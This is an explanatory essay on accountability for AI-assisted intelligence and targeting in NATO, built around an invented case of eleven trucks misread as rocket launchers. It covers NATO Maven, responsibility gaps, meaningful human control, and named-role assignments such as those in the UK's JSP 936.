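# Human responsibility for AI-assisted intelligence and military decisions in a defence alliance

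## How an alliance turns intelligence into decisions, and what AI does there

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a political and military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members gather intelligence on possible adversaries, share some of it with one another, and use it when they decide together whether to move troops, how to plan an operation, or what to attack in a war. Since 2025, NATO's operational command has used artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. The software marks objects in satellite pictures, merges reports from many sources, drafts summaries and proposes courses of action.

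A decision-support system is software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends a course of action, and leaves the decision to a person. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early systems used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

The ethical questions are whether people who rely on this software can keep to the standards they held without it, and whether anyone in particular is still accountable for the outcome. Both are harder to ensure in an alliance, because one country may take the picture, another country's general may give the order, and a third country's aircraft may fly the mission.

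### The path of one report

In a hypothetical NATO operation, a member state's satellite photographs eleven long trucks in a fenced yard outside a town. Each truck has a steel frame lying along its back. They may be rocket launchers or water-drilling rigs, which can look much the same from above.

A surveillance image belongs to the state that took it. NATO owns a few sensors, chiefly radar aircraft and a surveillance force based at Sigonella in Italy, but NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* lists them beside a much wider range of national satellites, ships, aircraft and ground troops. Since December 2025, a joint programme has also fed national and commercial satellite data into the operational command's intelligence work, according to *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*, published by NATO's technology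 agency, NCIA. As of 2005, members supplied almost all of NATO's intercepted communications. The US National Security Agency alone supplied more than 80 per cent and NATO collected none itself, according to an American document from that year that The Intercept's *SIGINT for NATO* (2018) made public.

Next, someone has to look at the images, and there are far too many for people to view them all. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery. The paper describes the American version of the system that NATO later bought. In that version, computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each likely target, and analysts review the labels. In the invented case, the model boxes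 all eleven trucks and labels them launchers because their shapes resemble the launchers in its training pictures. If those pictures included few drilling rigs, the resemblance is weak evidence that the trucks are launchers, and an analyst can't tell that from the yellow box.

In the analysis step, a person tries to work out what the trucks are doing there. An imagery analyst compares the yard with older pictures, with intercepted calls, and perhaps with what an informant said. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the American programme, told an interviewer that before such software his people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is his own impression of how his programme helped, but the complaint is common.

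At this stage, the software does much more than retrieve information. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a set of slides by the chief data officer of NATO's operational headquarters, describes the steps. A language model reads raw intelligence reports and extracts the people, places and equipment in them. It then suggests how these relate, forming a network that staff can use to build an enemy order of battle, the list of an opponent's units and what they have. Other tools clean the data. One matches records that seem to describe the same tank under two spellings. Another fills gaps in sensor data by estimating missing values from past patterns. The slides use the word "guess" for this, in quotation marks.

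Each of these can help or hurt the assessment of the eleven trucks. Matching could keep eleven trucks seen on two satellite passes from being counted as twenty-two. It could also wrongly merge the yard with a real launcher unit seen forty kilometres away last month, which would record the drilling rigs under that unit's name and history. An estimated value and an observed one look alike on a map unless the software marks the difference.

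Someone then writes up the intelligence. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, to draft routine reports, summarise long documents and translate technical material for staffs. The wording of a summary matters a good deal, because dropping "possibly" from "the trucks are possibly launchers" turns a possibility into a statement of fact.

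So far everything has happened inside one country, which now decides what to release to its allies and in what form. NATO promotes a "responsibility to share" over the older "need to know" rule, but accepts that allies will not automatically share everything. Finabel (2026) attributes the weakness of joint surveillance partly to its dependence on voluntary national contributions and to the limits states place on them. The NATO Defense College adds that members saw different threats, had different interests and distrusted one another. A state that does share may set a national caveat, a limit on how others may use its intelligence or its forces. *Coalition Operations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that staffs in coalition operations have tracked these caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". AI tools can look up the disclosure rules and help process release requests,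 and data tags can enforce some of the limits.

Secrecy about sources made intelligence harder to assess even before AI. The 2005 document mentions a NATO policy under which no nation may know what the others contributed. Under such a rule, a NATO analyst who receives two reports on the yard may not be able to tell whether they rest on two observations or on one that two countries passed along. The analyst may then count one observation twice, and software that treats the reports as agreement would make the same mistake faster.

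Inside NATO the report can take a military or a political route. On the military side it goes to the staff of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe at SHAPE, the headquarters near Mons in Belgium, or to a subordinate command. NATO's Intelligence Fusion Centre also produces assessments, which do not need unanimous approval from the Military Committee, the allies' senior military body, as the Greek institute RIEAS notes. On the political side the report goes to the Joint Intelligence and Security Division in Brussels. NATO (2017) called the division's creation the most significant reform in the history of allied intelligence. Its first head had to merge the civilian and military strands and support the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, according to ICDS's *Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven*. Although the head judges what the national services send, a later head, David Cattler,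 described the job in The CyberWire's *NATO’s Assistant Secretary General for Intelligence & Security* as both advising the Secretary General and being an advocate for those services.

Suppose a second ally has photographed the same yard and its model labels the trucks as civilian. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a similar conflict, in which two countries train models on their own pictures with their own labelling habits and a commander receives contradictory reports. The commander's staff can phone two human analysts who disagree and ask why, but to understand a disagreement between models they would need to know what each was trained on and how much confidence its builders have in a given score. Lynch complained that NATO has no agreed standard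 for documenting either.

### Who decides

For a military decision, staff officers turn the assessment into options, and AI is now used in this step too. The American version of Maven ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike a chosen target, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates whole courses of action for a commander's staff. The commander then picks one, changes one or rejects them all.

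A NATO commander who has made a decision still depends on member governments, which lend forces to an operation but keep ultimate authority over them. A government can withdraw its pilots or forbid them to attack certain kinds of target. At least two chains of command, NATO's and that of the country whose aircraft would fly, therefore have a say in whether the yard is attacked.

The Council's members decide by consensus whether to go to war and what an operation is for. No committee at any level takes votes, and NATO describes every decision as the collective will of all its sovereign members. In practice, consensus means that no government objects. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, gives the example of Kosovo in 1999. Greece was widely known to be deeply uneasy about war with Serbia, but it chose not to object, and the alliance went ahead. AI affects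 these decisions indirectly, through the assessments that governments and their ambassadors read beforehand.

Consensus makes it harder to say who is answerable for a NATO decision, because it spreads responsibility over 32 governments, some of which agreed only by not objecting. Responsibility in NATO was therefore already unclear before the use of AI became a concern.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

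An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The model that drew boxes around the eleven trucks could be used in such a weapon. When it only marks trucks on a screen, nothing further happens until a person acts. If it were built into a missile's guidance system, its output could steer the missile into a truck.

Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are an example. The usual objection to autonomous weapons is that no human decides on the particular killing, which is not true of a decision-support system, because a person still makes the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking or to miss what the machine does not report, can affect people who use decision-support systems, but it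 cannot arise with a weapon that needs nobody's acceptance.

The line between providing information and acting on it is clear in principle but less clear in the products. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a military decision-support system. Five concern information: taking in data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays and reports, sharing a common body of knowledge, and connecting to existing systems. The other is automating steps that carry out a decision after someone has made it. In public demonstrations of the American Maven system, a user selects a target the AI has found, compares the weapons within reach and orders the strike on one screen.

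NATO's programme managers talk about moving further in this direction. The programme's director, US Army Colonel Arnel David, spoke of a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain" in a speech covered in *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), published by the military communications association AFCEA. His head of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, said in an interview for AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that machines must exchange data directly and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change a fight that is going badly. These remarks concern the speed at which data moves, and passing data between machines is not the same as choosing a target. Still, each automatic step between the satellite and the aircraft removes a point at which someone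 might have looked at the trucks again.

### NATO Maven

The central system is the Maven Smart System NATO, or NATO Maven, a data and command platform from the American company Palantir. It descends from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. NATO's technology agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement. The NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls this one of the fastest procurements in the alliance's history and lists the system's intended uses as intelligence fusion, targeting, battlefield awareness, planning and faster decisions.

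On 22 June 2026 the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. The fullest official account is the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a SHAPE story on the centre's website. It reports that the agency confirmed in a letter to SHAPE of 26 June that the system met all of the operational command's requirements. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board fully cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, takes the same date from SHAPE's press release. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from the end of November 2026, mentions only "initial operating capability", but NATO's account is more authoritative on this point.

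Accreditation concerns whether the system can hold secrets safely, and the capability milestone records that the product meets the command's requirements. Neither approval measures how often officers who use NATO Maven reach correct judgements compared with those who do not, and NATO's announcement gives no figures on this. CSET puts the time to full accreditation at one year, with a first approval after six months, whereas American networks can take 18 months. The shorter time may reflect good preparation as easily as haste.

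The platform can run different AI models. NATO names models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and Gustave's slides list Mistral Small and Meta's Llama as deployed. An organisation can install both language models on its own machines, which fits David's insistence that NATO owns all the data and keeps it on its own servers. The American version has relied on a different model, Anthropic's Claude, and draws on different data, so results from one version are only rough evidence about the other.

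David told AFCEA that by mid-2026 NATO Maven had more than 10,000 users and a core team of eight. The user figure doesn't show how many people rely on its AI features in their daily work. Vice Admiral James Morley was deputy commander of a NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that was about to receive the system. He told Janes (2026) in March that NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what it could do.

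The best-known figure about Maven comes from the US Army. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS ties a similar comparison to a series of exercises. AI cannot explain the whole difference, because it is easier to do well in an exercise than in a war, and computing made twenty years of ordinary progress between the two dates. But even a much smaller reduction would matter here, because while some of the people removed did clerical work, others were in a position to notice that an apparent launcher was a drilling rig.

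### What it means to be responsible

Suppose nobody noticed. The analyst confirmed the label, the commander approved an attack, and an allied aircraft destroyed the yard and killed six members of a drilling crew. Who is responsible? "Responsible" has several meanings, and people who argue about AI and responsibility often use different ones without saying so.

Everything that helped cause the deaths is causally responsible for them, including the model's error, the limited training data, the analyst's click, the order and the bomb. Software can be responsible in this sense, as ice can be for a car crash, but causal responsibility does not establish whether anyone is to blame.

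A person's job determines which tasks they are responsible for. The analyst was responsible for checking the label, and the commander was responsible for approving the attack. This kind of responsibility exists before anything goes wrong, and an organisation can assign it in writing.

People are morally responsible when others may fairly blame them. How much blame is fair depends on what they knew or should have known and how much control they had. An analyst who had an hour to examine a picture but didn't look at it deserves blame. If the analyst had to confirm three hundred labels in a shift, they deserve much less, and some of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace. When no one had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

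Legal responsibility is liability under a particular body of law. The state that flew the mission might owe reparation if the attack broke the law of armed conflict, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Convicting the commander of a war crime would generally require proof of intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake would not normally be enough.

A person is accountable for a decision if she has to explain it to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A commander is accountable if an inquiry can summon her, review the information she had and end her career. The inquiry may also clear her, since a person can be accountable without being to blame. Where secrecy protects a decision, the person to blame may never have to account for it.

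Software can be responsible only in the causal sense. It can perform a task, but the prospect of a reprimand, a prison sentence or shame gives it no reason to take more care. People and institutions must hold the other kinds of responsibility, and the practical problem is to organise the work so that they can.

### Three tests for keeping ethical standards

The allies adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021, but CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* (2024) pointed out that each still needed detailed guidance. Members have since come to disagree more about what responsible use requires. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes an American policy that increasingly puts speed first and a European one more concerned with safety, transparency and accountability. Members need to agree on less if they compare work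 done with AI to the same work done without it, rather than to an ideal. The test is whether the work with AI is at least as good in three respects.

**Are people treated at least as lawfully?** Serious errors also happened without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A system that made such errors less frequent would be a moral gain, and refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

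A lower error rate can still mean more errors if the force attacks more targets, however. CSIS reports that American forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. As a hypothetical example, a force that attacks 100 targets a day without AI and gets 2 per cent of them wrong hits the wrong people in two attacks a day. If it attacks 1,000 a day with AI and gets 1 per cent wrong, it hits the wrong people in ten, even though the error rate has halved. A defender of the system can answer that the force would have attacked many of those targets anyway over the following week, or that faster attacks shorten the war. That may be true, and it is a reason to count errors over the whole campaign as well as per attack. Under the law, each attack is judged separately, so a low total of errors does not excuse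 a careless strike.

**Are evidence and doubt reported at least as honestly?** For the eleven trucks, checking this means following the word "possibly" from the first analyst to the commander and seeing where it disappears. Human staffs also lose such words, especially on slides, so a fair comparison runs the same raw reports through both processes and checks whether the final reader can tell what someone observed, what someone inferred and what the software filled in.

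**Can an identifiable person still answer for the result?** Responsibility is already hard to trace without AI because the Council decides by consensus and sources are secret, so AI might easily match or improve on current practice. Lubecke calls NATO Maven a step forward in accountability, and a platform that logs each action could show who confirmed a label and when, which a telephone call in 1999 did not. But the log only establishes who clicked. To answer for what happened to the drilling crew, that person must also have had the time, information and authority to say no.

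All three tests require someone to measure work done without AI, and that is getting harder. Kunertova warns that people lose skills as they delegate tasks to machines. Once a headquarters has cut its staff to fit the software, few people remain who could do the job without it, so the comparison has to start while they are still there.

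## Deciding who answers for what before AI is used

Everyone involved in the attack on the drilling crew might have a good excuse. The analyst had a minute and a half to examine the picture. The commander relied on a trained analyst, as commanders must. The engineers who built the model had never heard of the yard, and nobody had asked them whether it could tell a launcher from a drilling rig. If all of this is true, an inquiry into the six deaths could find nobody to blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such cases exist. The dispute matters in practice because most of the conditions for fairly holding someone answerable must be in place before anyone uses the software.

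### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Written out step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had enough control over what happened, and knew or should have known enough to act differently.
2. A system that learns from data can behave in ways that its makers and users can neither predict nor control.
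3. When such a system does harm, there may therefore be no person who had enough control and knowledge.
4. Blaming the system instead makes no sense.
5. So for some harms there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) summarises Matthias as holding that nobody can predict a learning machine's behaviour, even in principle. Sparrow asked who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmer may have warned the buyers that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander who launched it did not control which target it chose. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

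*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes a view of blame in which one person forms an intention, makes a decision and acts, and the act has consequences. This view doesn't fit AI well, which spreads the same steps over the people who choose a system's purpose, design it, collect its data, train it, test it and use it.

Few people dispute that blame requires control and knowledge, but much depends on what a person should have known. A driver who ignored a brake warning for a month is to blame for the resulting crash, even if he did not foresee it.

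Nobody can say in advance which truck a large model will mislabel, but people can often measure how frequently it mislabels trucks, and that may be all the knowledge that fair blame requires. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down this year, yet its customers could fairly blame it for keeping too little money to pay their claims. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, similarly accepts that an individual output may be impossible to explain and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. This only works if the tests resembled the real conditions, so an error rate measured on desert pictures is poor evidence of how often the model will mislabel trucks in a muddy yard in winter.

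### The argument applied to decision support

Systems that only advise get little attention in the debate about human control, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out, even though they shape what commanders do. One reason is that a person still decides, so that person seems obviously responsible.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give an example in which this is right. A security service uses an opaque model, meaning that nobody can follow how it gets from input to output, to flag possible threats. The model flags an unarmed person. A staff member reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Nobody could have predicted the error, but the reviewer only had to recognise it, which is much easier. The reviewer could do this because the footage was evidence that did not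 depend on the model.

For the eleven trucks, similar evidence might be older pictures, an intercepted call or an answer from the local water company. If the analyst has such evidence and time to use it, she has both control and knowledge, so there is no gap in responsibility.

Her position is worse when everything she sees has passed through the same software. Suppose a language model has read four thousand reports and drawn a diagram linking the yard to a rocket brigade. She has no footage to watch and has time to open only some of the reports. But she can still choose to write "I could not check this". If she passes the diagram on as fact, she may deserve blame for doing so, even though she could not have known it was wrong.

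The case for a gap in responsibility is strongest when the software leaves something out. Suppose the model draws no box around a real launcher in another yard because a net covers half of it, and a rocket from that launcher kills nine allied soldiers the next night. No analyst rejected the launcher as a target, because no analyst saw it. A person still decides, but only about what the software passes on. Someone did choose the detection threshold, the score above which the model draws a box, and someone decided that nobody would look through the unmarked pictures. Those people are responsible for their choices, but they probably thought of them as technical settings or staffing matters, and may not have known that they were deciding which launchers a person would ever see.

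So the argument still applies in part to decision support, which shifts the doubtful cases from the moment of approval to earlier choices about what to rely on and what to ignore.

### Replies to the argument

*The Accountability Horizon* divides philosophers into fatalists, who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. Most of the useful proposals fall between these two positions.

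One option is for somebody to accept responsibility in advance. A senior officer, for example, could sign a statement that she will answer for whatever the system does in her headquarters, including things she could not foresee. Navies have long treated captains in roughly this way, and a captain may have to answer for a grounding that happened while he was asleep. The philosopher Goetze has proposed a related idea, that people have vicarious responsibility for a system because they are morally entangled with it, much as a parent may feel bound to pay for a window their child broke.

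This ensures that someone has to explain what happened, and it gives that person a reason to ask hard questions before signing. But signing doesn't give anyone control or knowledge. If the officer had neither, blaming her is still unfair, even though she agreed to it. Her agreement also means little if refusing would have ended her career. The practical test is whether she could have refused to sign and kept the system switched off.

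Another reply is that choosing to rely on the system can itself be negligent. Wood and Rebera note that using an opaque system may be negligent if its unpredictability is likely to lead to dangerous outcomes that users can foresee. Users need not foresee the particular error. If a headquarters knows that its model's training data included no drilling rigs, and uses the model in a region full of them, it can't excuse an error about one rig by saying that it didn't foresee that specific error.

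Negligence covers many of the cases that Matthias and Sparrow worried about, but not errors that happen despite proper care. Even if the headquarters tested the model properly, trained its analysts and gave them time, some errors will still get through. It is also hard to judge how much care is enough when there is little agreed practice to compare with. NATO's lack of a standard for documenting models, which Major General Lynch complained about, makes this harder, because a commander can't be faulted for failing to read a document that no one was required to write. Refusing to use a system can also be negligent if the system would have prevented more errors than it caused.

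A broader reply is that responsibility can move from one person to another but can't disappear. People design the system, buy it and decide where to use it, so responsibility that seems to have vanished has moved to one of them. Wood and Rebera claim more modestly that giving people a prominent place in the arrangements around an opaque system keeps appropriate chains of responsibility in place. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, goes further and argues that autonomous AI does not create a responsibility gap. Ordinary people seem to think along similar lines. *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across the whole network of humans and machines, although their answers don't settle what is fair.

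This seems right as a claim about tasks, since someone always chose to put the system into use and an organisation can always say whose job that was. It is less convincing as a claim about blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity that someone must bear. The engineers may have used the best pictures they could get, the analyst may have followed a sensible checklist, and the commander may have asked the right question and received an honest but wrong answer. Each would then have contributed to the deaths without doing anything blameworthy, and the result would be a tragic accident of a kind that wars produced long before AI. The reply also leaves open how large each person's share of responsibility is, and whether they ever learned of it.

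All these replies are mainly about blame, but other parts of responsibility can also be missing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* distinguishes four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to others why the decision came out as it did. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from the institutions that act for them. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. NATO could punish an analyst and still leave the other three gaps open. Explaining decisions to the public is particularly hard for an alliance because the sources are secret and belong to different states. An alliance can do most beforehand about the active responsibility gap, and doing so is worthwhile even if philosophers never agree about blame.

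### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the most common name for what people need in order to be answerable. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, write in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that the campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons. They also report that several states find it too ambiguous to write into law or policy. Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, describes a "plethora" of seemingly diverging versions.

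The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave "meaningful human control" a more exact meaning in 2018 with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system, including the staff and procedures around the software, responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The reason for reporting the eleven trucks is that they may be weapons, but the model responds to their shape. To track the right reason, the whole arrangement must respond when the facts change, even if the picture stays the same. Suppose the analyst learns that the yard belongs to a drilling company. The arrangement tracks if she corrects the label and every map and summary changes with it, but not if the commander's map still shows eleven launchers the next morning.

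Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

*The decision no one authored*, a self-published essay, objects that tracing an outcome to somebody may still leave what it calls an answerability gap, because that person may never have exercised judgement about the decision. The objection is strongest against organisations that treat tracing as paperwork, since the condition requires more than that. But part of it still applies, because an engineer may understand the model perfectly and accept responsibility for it without having considered the yard, while the analyst who did consider the yard may know nothing about the model. To answer for the report, someone has to connect the engineer's understanding of the model with the analyst's judgement about the yard.

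A NATO research group worked on a more practical version for four years. Boardman and McNeish give its working description, which is roughly that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, so as to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. The description builds on six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team. They are matters of degree, and each is easy to turn into a question for the analyst's supervisor:

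- Can she choose from all the possible courses of action, or only from those on the screen?
- Can she change what the system does, now or by setting limits beforehand?
- Does she have time to take in the information and act on it?
- Does she understand the situation on the ground well enough?
- Does she understand the system's state, including where its information came from and how good it is?
- Can she predict how it will behave in different conditions?

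When most of the answers are no, the result is what diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have called nominal human control. A person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no influence on what happens.

Boardman and McNeish point out that live supervision is sometimes impossible because communications fail, events move too fast or there is too much information for anyone to take in. People may then have to exercise control in advance. For example, a headquarters might rule that no label may stay on the commander's map for more than six hours unless an analyst renews it. Whoever writes the rule exercises real control but has to think through the exceptions before knowing the specific case.

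The group's full report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) released it on 14 January 2026. The report classifies control by when people exercise it, whether one person or several do so, and whether it is direct or indirect. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group concluded that meaningful control belongs to a whole arrangement of people and technology and needs attention throughout a system's life. The report offers 17 possible methods, including design practices, measures of how well users understand a situation, and training, and a "holistic bowtie model" that relates methods at the individual, organisational and societal levels. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*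 adds that the group sees no universal solution and hopes others will develop the methods further. A headquarters can draw on these methods but will still have to decide for itself how many minutes an analyst needs.

### Many hands and the nearest operator

In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed. He favoured this over the two usual approaches because blaming the person at the top ignores what that person could have known, and blaming everyone together excuses each individual.

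NATO's decisions involved many people before it used AI. NATO Maven adds more, including some outside any chain of command, such as the staff of Palantir and of the companies that made the language models. An inquiry into the eleven trucks might have to question people in four countries and three firms, most of whom would never have heard of one another.

When many people contribute to a failure, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to it, rather than on no one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, while the technology's reputation stays intact. The analyst who clicked "confirm" is an obvious candidate because the log contains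 her name but may not record the choice of training pictures.

Operators may also take more than their share of blame without pressure from superiors. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that they blame themselves disproportionately when a human-machine team fails, but share the credit when it succeeds. The same review describes the opposite tendency, moral outsourcing, in which decision-makers use a seemingly objective recommendation to distance themselves from the decision. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) treats this as most worrying in leaders. It argues that when enough confidence scores and procedural checks separate leaders from the use of force, they may treat the machine's output as "moral insulation" and feel that the violence was technically authorised rather than their own.

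These tendencies can occur in the same headquarters. If a general feels insulated from responsibility and an analyst feels guilty, their sense of responsibility is the reverse of what it should be, because the general had far more influence over how the analyst worked.

### An experiment on overseers

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a simulated delivery drone to test how much choice a person needs before feeling responsible. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after cleaning the data. Each participant watched ten videos of drone flights. Thirty seconds into each video, a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera meant the participant had to take over. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

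A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left participants six, four, two or one to choose from, and it never removed the correct action. On the last flight, however, all six actions led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and answered similar questions about the system and its developer.

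People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. According to the paper's abstract, views of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results section gives a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Views of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

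Participants offered only one action also made the best and fastest decisions. This is unsurprising, since almost the only mistake they could make was to reject the AI's choice. Cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve accuracy.

The study has limits, several of which Faas and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were not trained overseers, nothing real was at stake, and nobody asked them about the organisation that deployed the drone. The main result is also hard to interpret. People with several options could make mistakes in the first nine flights, and some did, so their higher ratings may partly reflect crashes they had caused. If they were thinking of the last crash, they felt responsible for something they could not have prevented. Either way, feeling responsible is poor evidence of being responsible, and an organisation could make overseers feel responsible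 just by adding buttons to their controls.

Still, the result is a reason to avoid one common arrangement, in which a headquarters names an overseer whose only real option is to approve. The headquarters should expect that person to feel less responsible, and the feeling would be largely correct. An option to reject is not enough by itself. Participants could always reject everything, but that could not rescue the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. For the analyst, "reject" becomes a real choice if it leads to a further check, such as a second analyst or a new satellite pass, and if using it does not count against her.

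More encouragingly, two options were enough, so a system may be able to remove clearly bad courses of action without making its users feel like bystanders. But the AI in the experiment never removed the right answer. When real software does, as it sometimes will, the person choosing between the remaining two options won't know.

### Who answers for one warning report

Suppose the eleven trucks lead to a warning instead of an attack. The report lists eleven possible rocket launchers in a yard within range of an allied town, and a NATO commander has to decide whether to put air-defence units on higher alert. The table assigns one person to each part of the work. It is an illustration with invented times and does not describe NATO's current practice.

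| Part of the work | Who answers for it | Authority needed | Knowledge needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The collection manager of the state that owns the satellite | To hold back or mark pictures that are unfit for the model | The time, place and sensor of each picture, and any later processing | Before the pictures enter the platform |
| Model | The officer who accepted it for this use | To set the detection threshold, restrict the model to certain regions or switch it off | What it learned from, how often it mistakes civilian trucks for launchers, and where nobody has tested it | Several weeks before first use, and the same day when someone reports an error |
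| Analysis | The senior analyst who signs the report | To reject a label, write "unknown" or wait for another picture | The original pictures, some evidence from outside the model, and the model's known weaknesses | An hour for the eleven trucks |
| Release | The disclosure officer of the same state | To refuse or shorten the report, but not to remove its expressions of doubt | What would expose a source, which national caveats apply, and which passages software wrote | Half an hour, while the analyst is still on duty |
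| Decision | The commander who changes the alert level | To act, wait or send the report back | How sure the analyst is and why, what else the trucks might be, and what a false alarm would cost | Long enough to ask the analyst a question and hear the answer |

Naming one person for each task takes more effort than the alternatives and requires people to agree on where each task begins and ends. Having the commander answer for everything would be simpler, fit military tradition and leave no doubt about who is responsible. But she can't know what the model learned from, so she would either ask about it every time or, more likely, stop asking. A committee could answer for the whole report, but then Thompson's objection applies.

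Such a table is most likely to fail at those borders. For example, software may merge two records because it classifies them as the same unit. The satellite's owner isn't responsible for that software, and the analyst, who may never notice the merge, isn't obviously responsible either. It would make sense for the officer who accepted the model to answer for every tool that changes a record, including tools that don't look like AI. The same officer should answer for launchers that the model fails to mark, since nobody later in the process could have seen them.

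The table should also name whoever sets the analyst's pace of work. With 300 labels to get through in an eight-hour shift, she has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If the table names only her, an inquiry could blame her for mistakes caused by a pace that someone else set.

Easily checked signs that an assignment exists only on paper include an analyst who has never rejected a label, approvals that arrive a few seconds apart, and an officer named for the model who has since moved to another post or can't find out what data it was trained on. Another check is to telephone the people on the list and ask what they answer for, because the list has already failed if the question surprises any of them.

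The table makes sure that each task has someone who can do it properly, so it is fair to blame that person if they do not. It does not settle who is guilty of what if the warning turns out to be wrong, because criminal liability and the responsibility of states towards one another follow their own rules.

### Named roles in British policy

JSP 936, from November 2024, shows how one NATO member assigns such roles. It covers image-recognition software for surveillance and tools that suggest courses of action, so it would apply to the case of the eleven trucks. The policy describes humans as unique moral agents who retain responsibility for lawful and ethical use. It also states that the operator is not solely responsible for a system's behaviour, which directly addresses Elish's point. The people who govern a project must identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the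 correctness of the training data. They must also set out who is ultimately responsible for each agreed use, and review this if the use changes.

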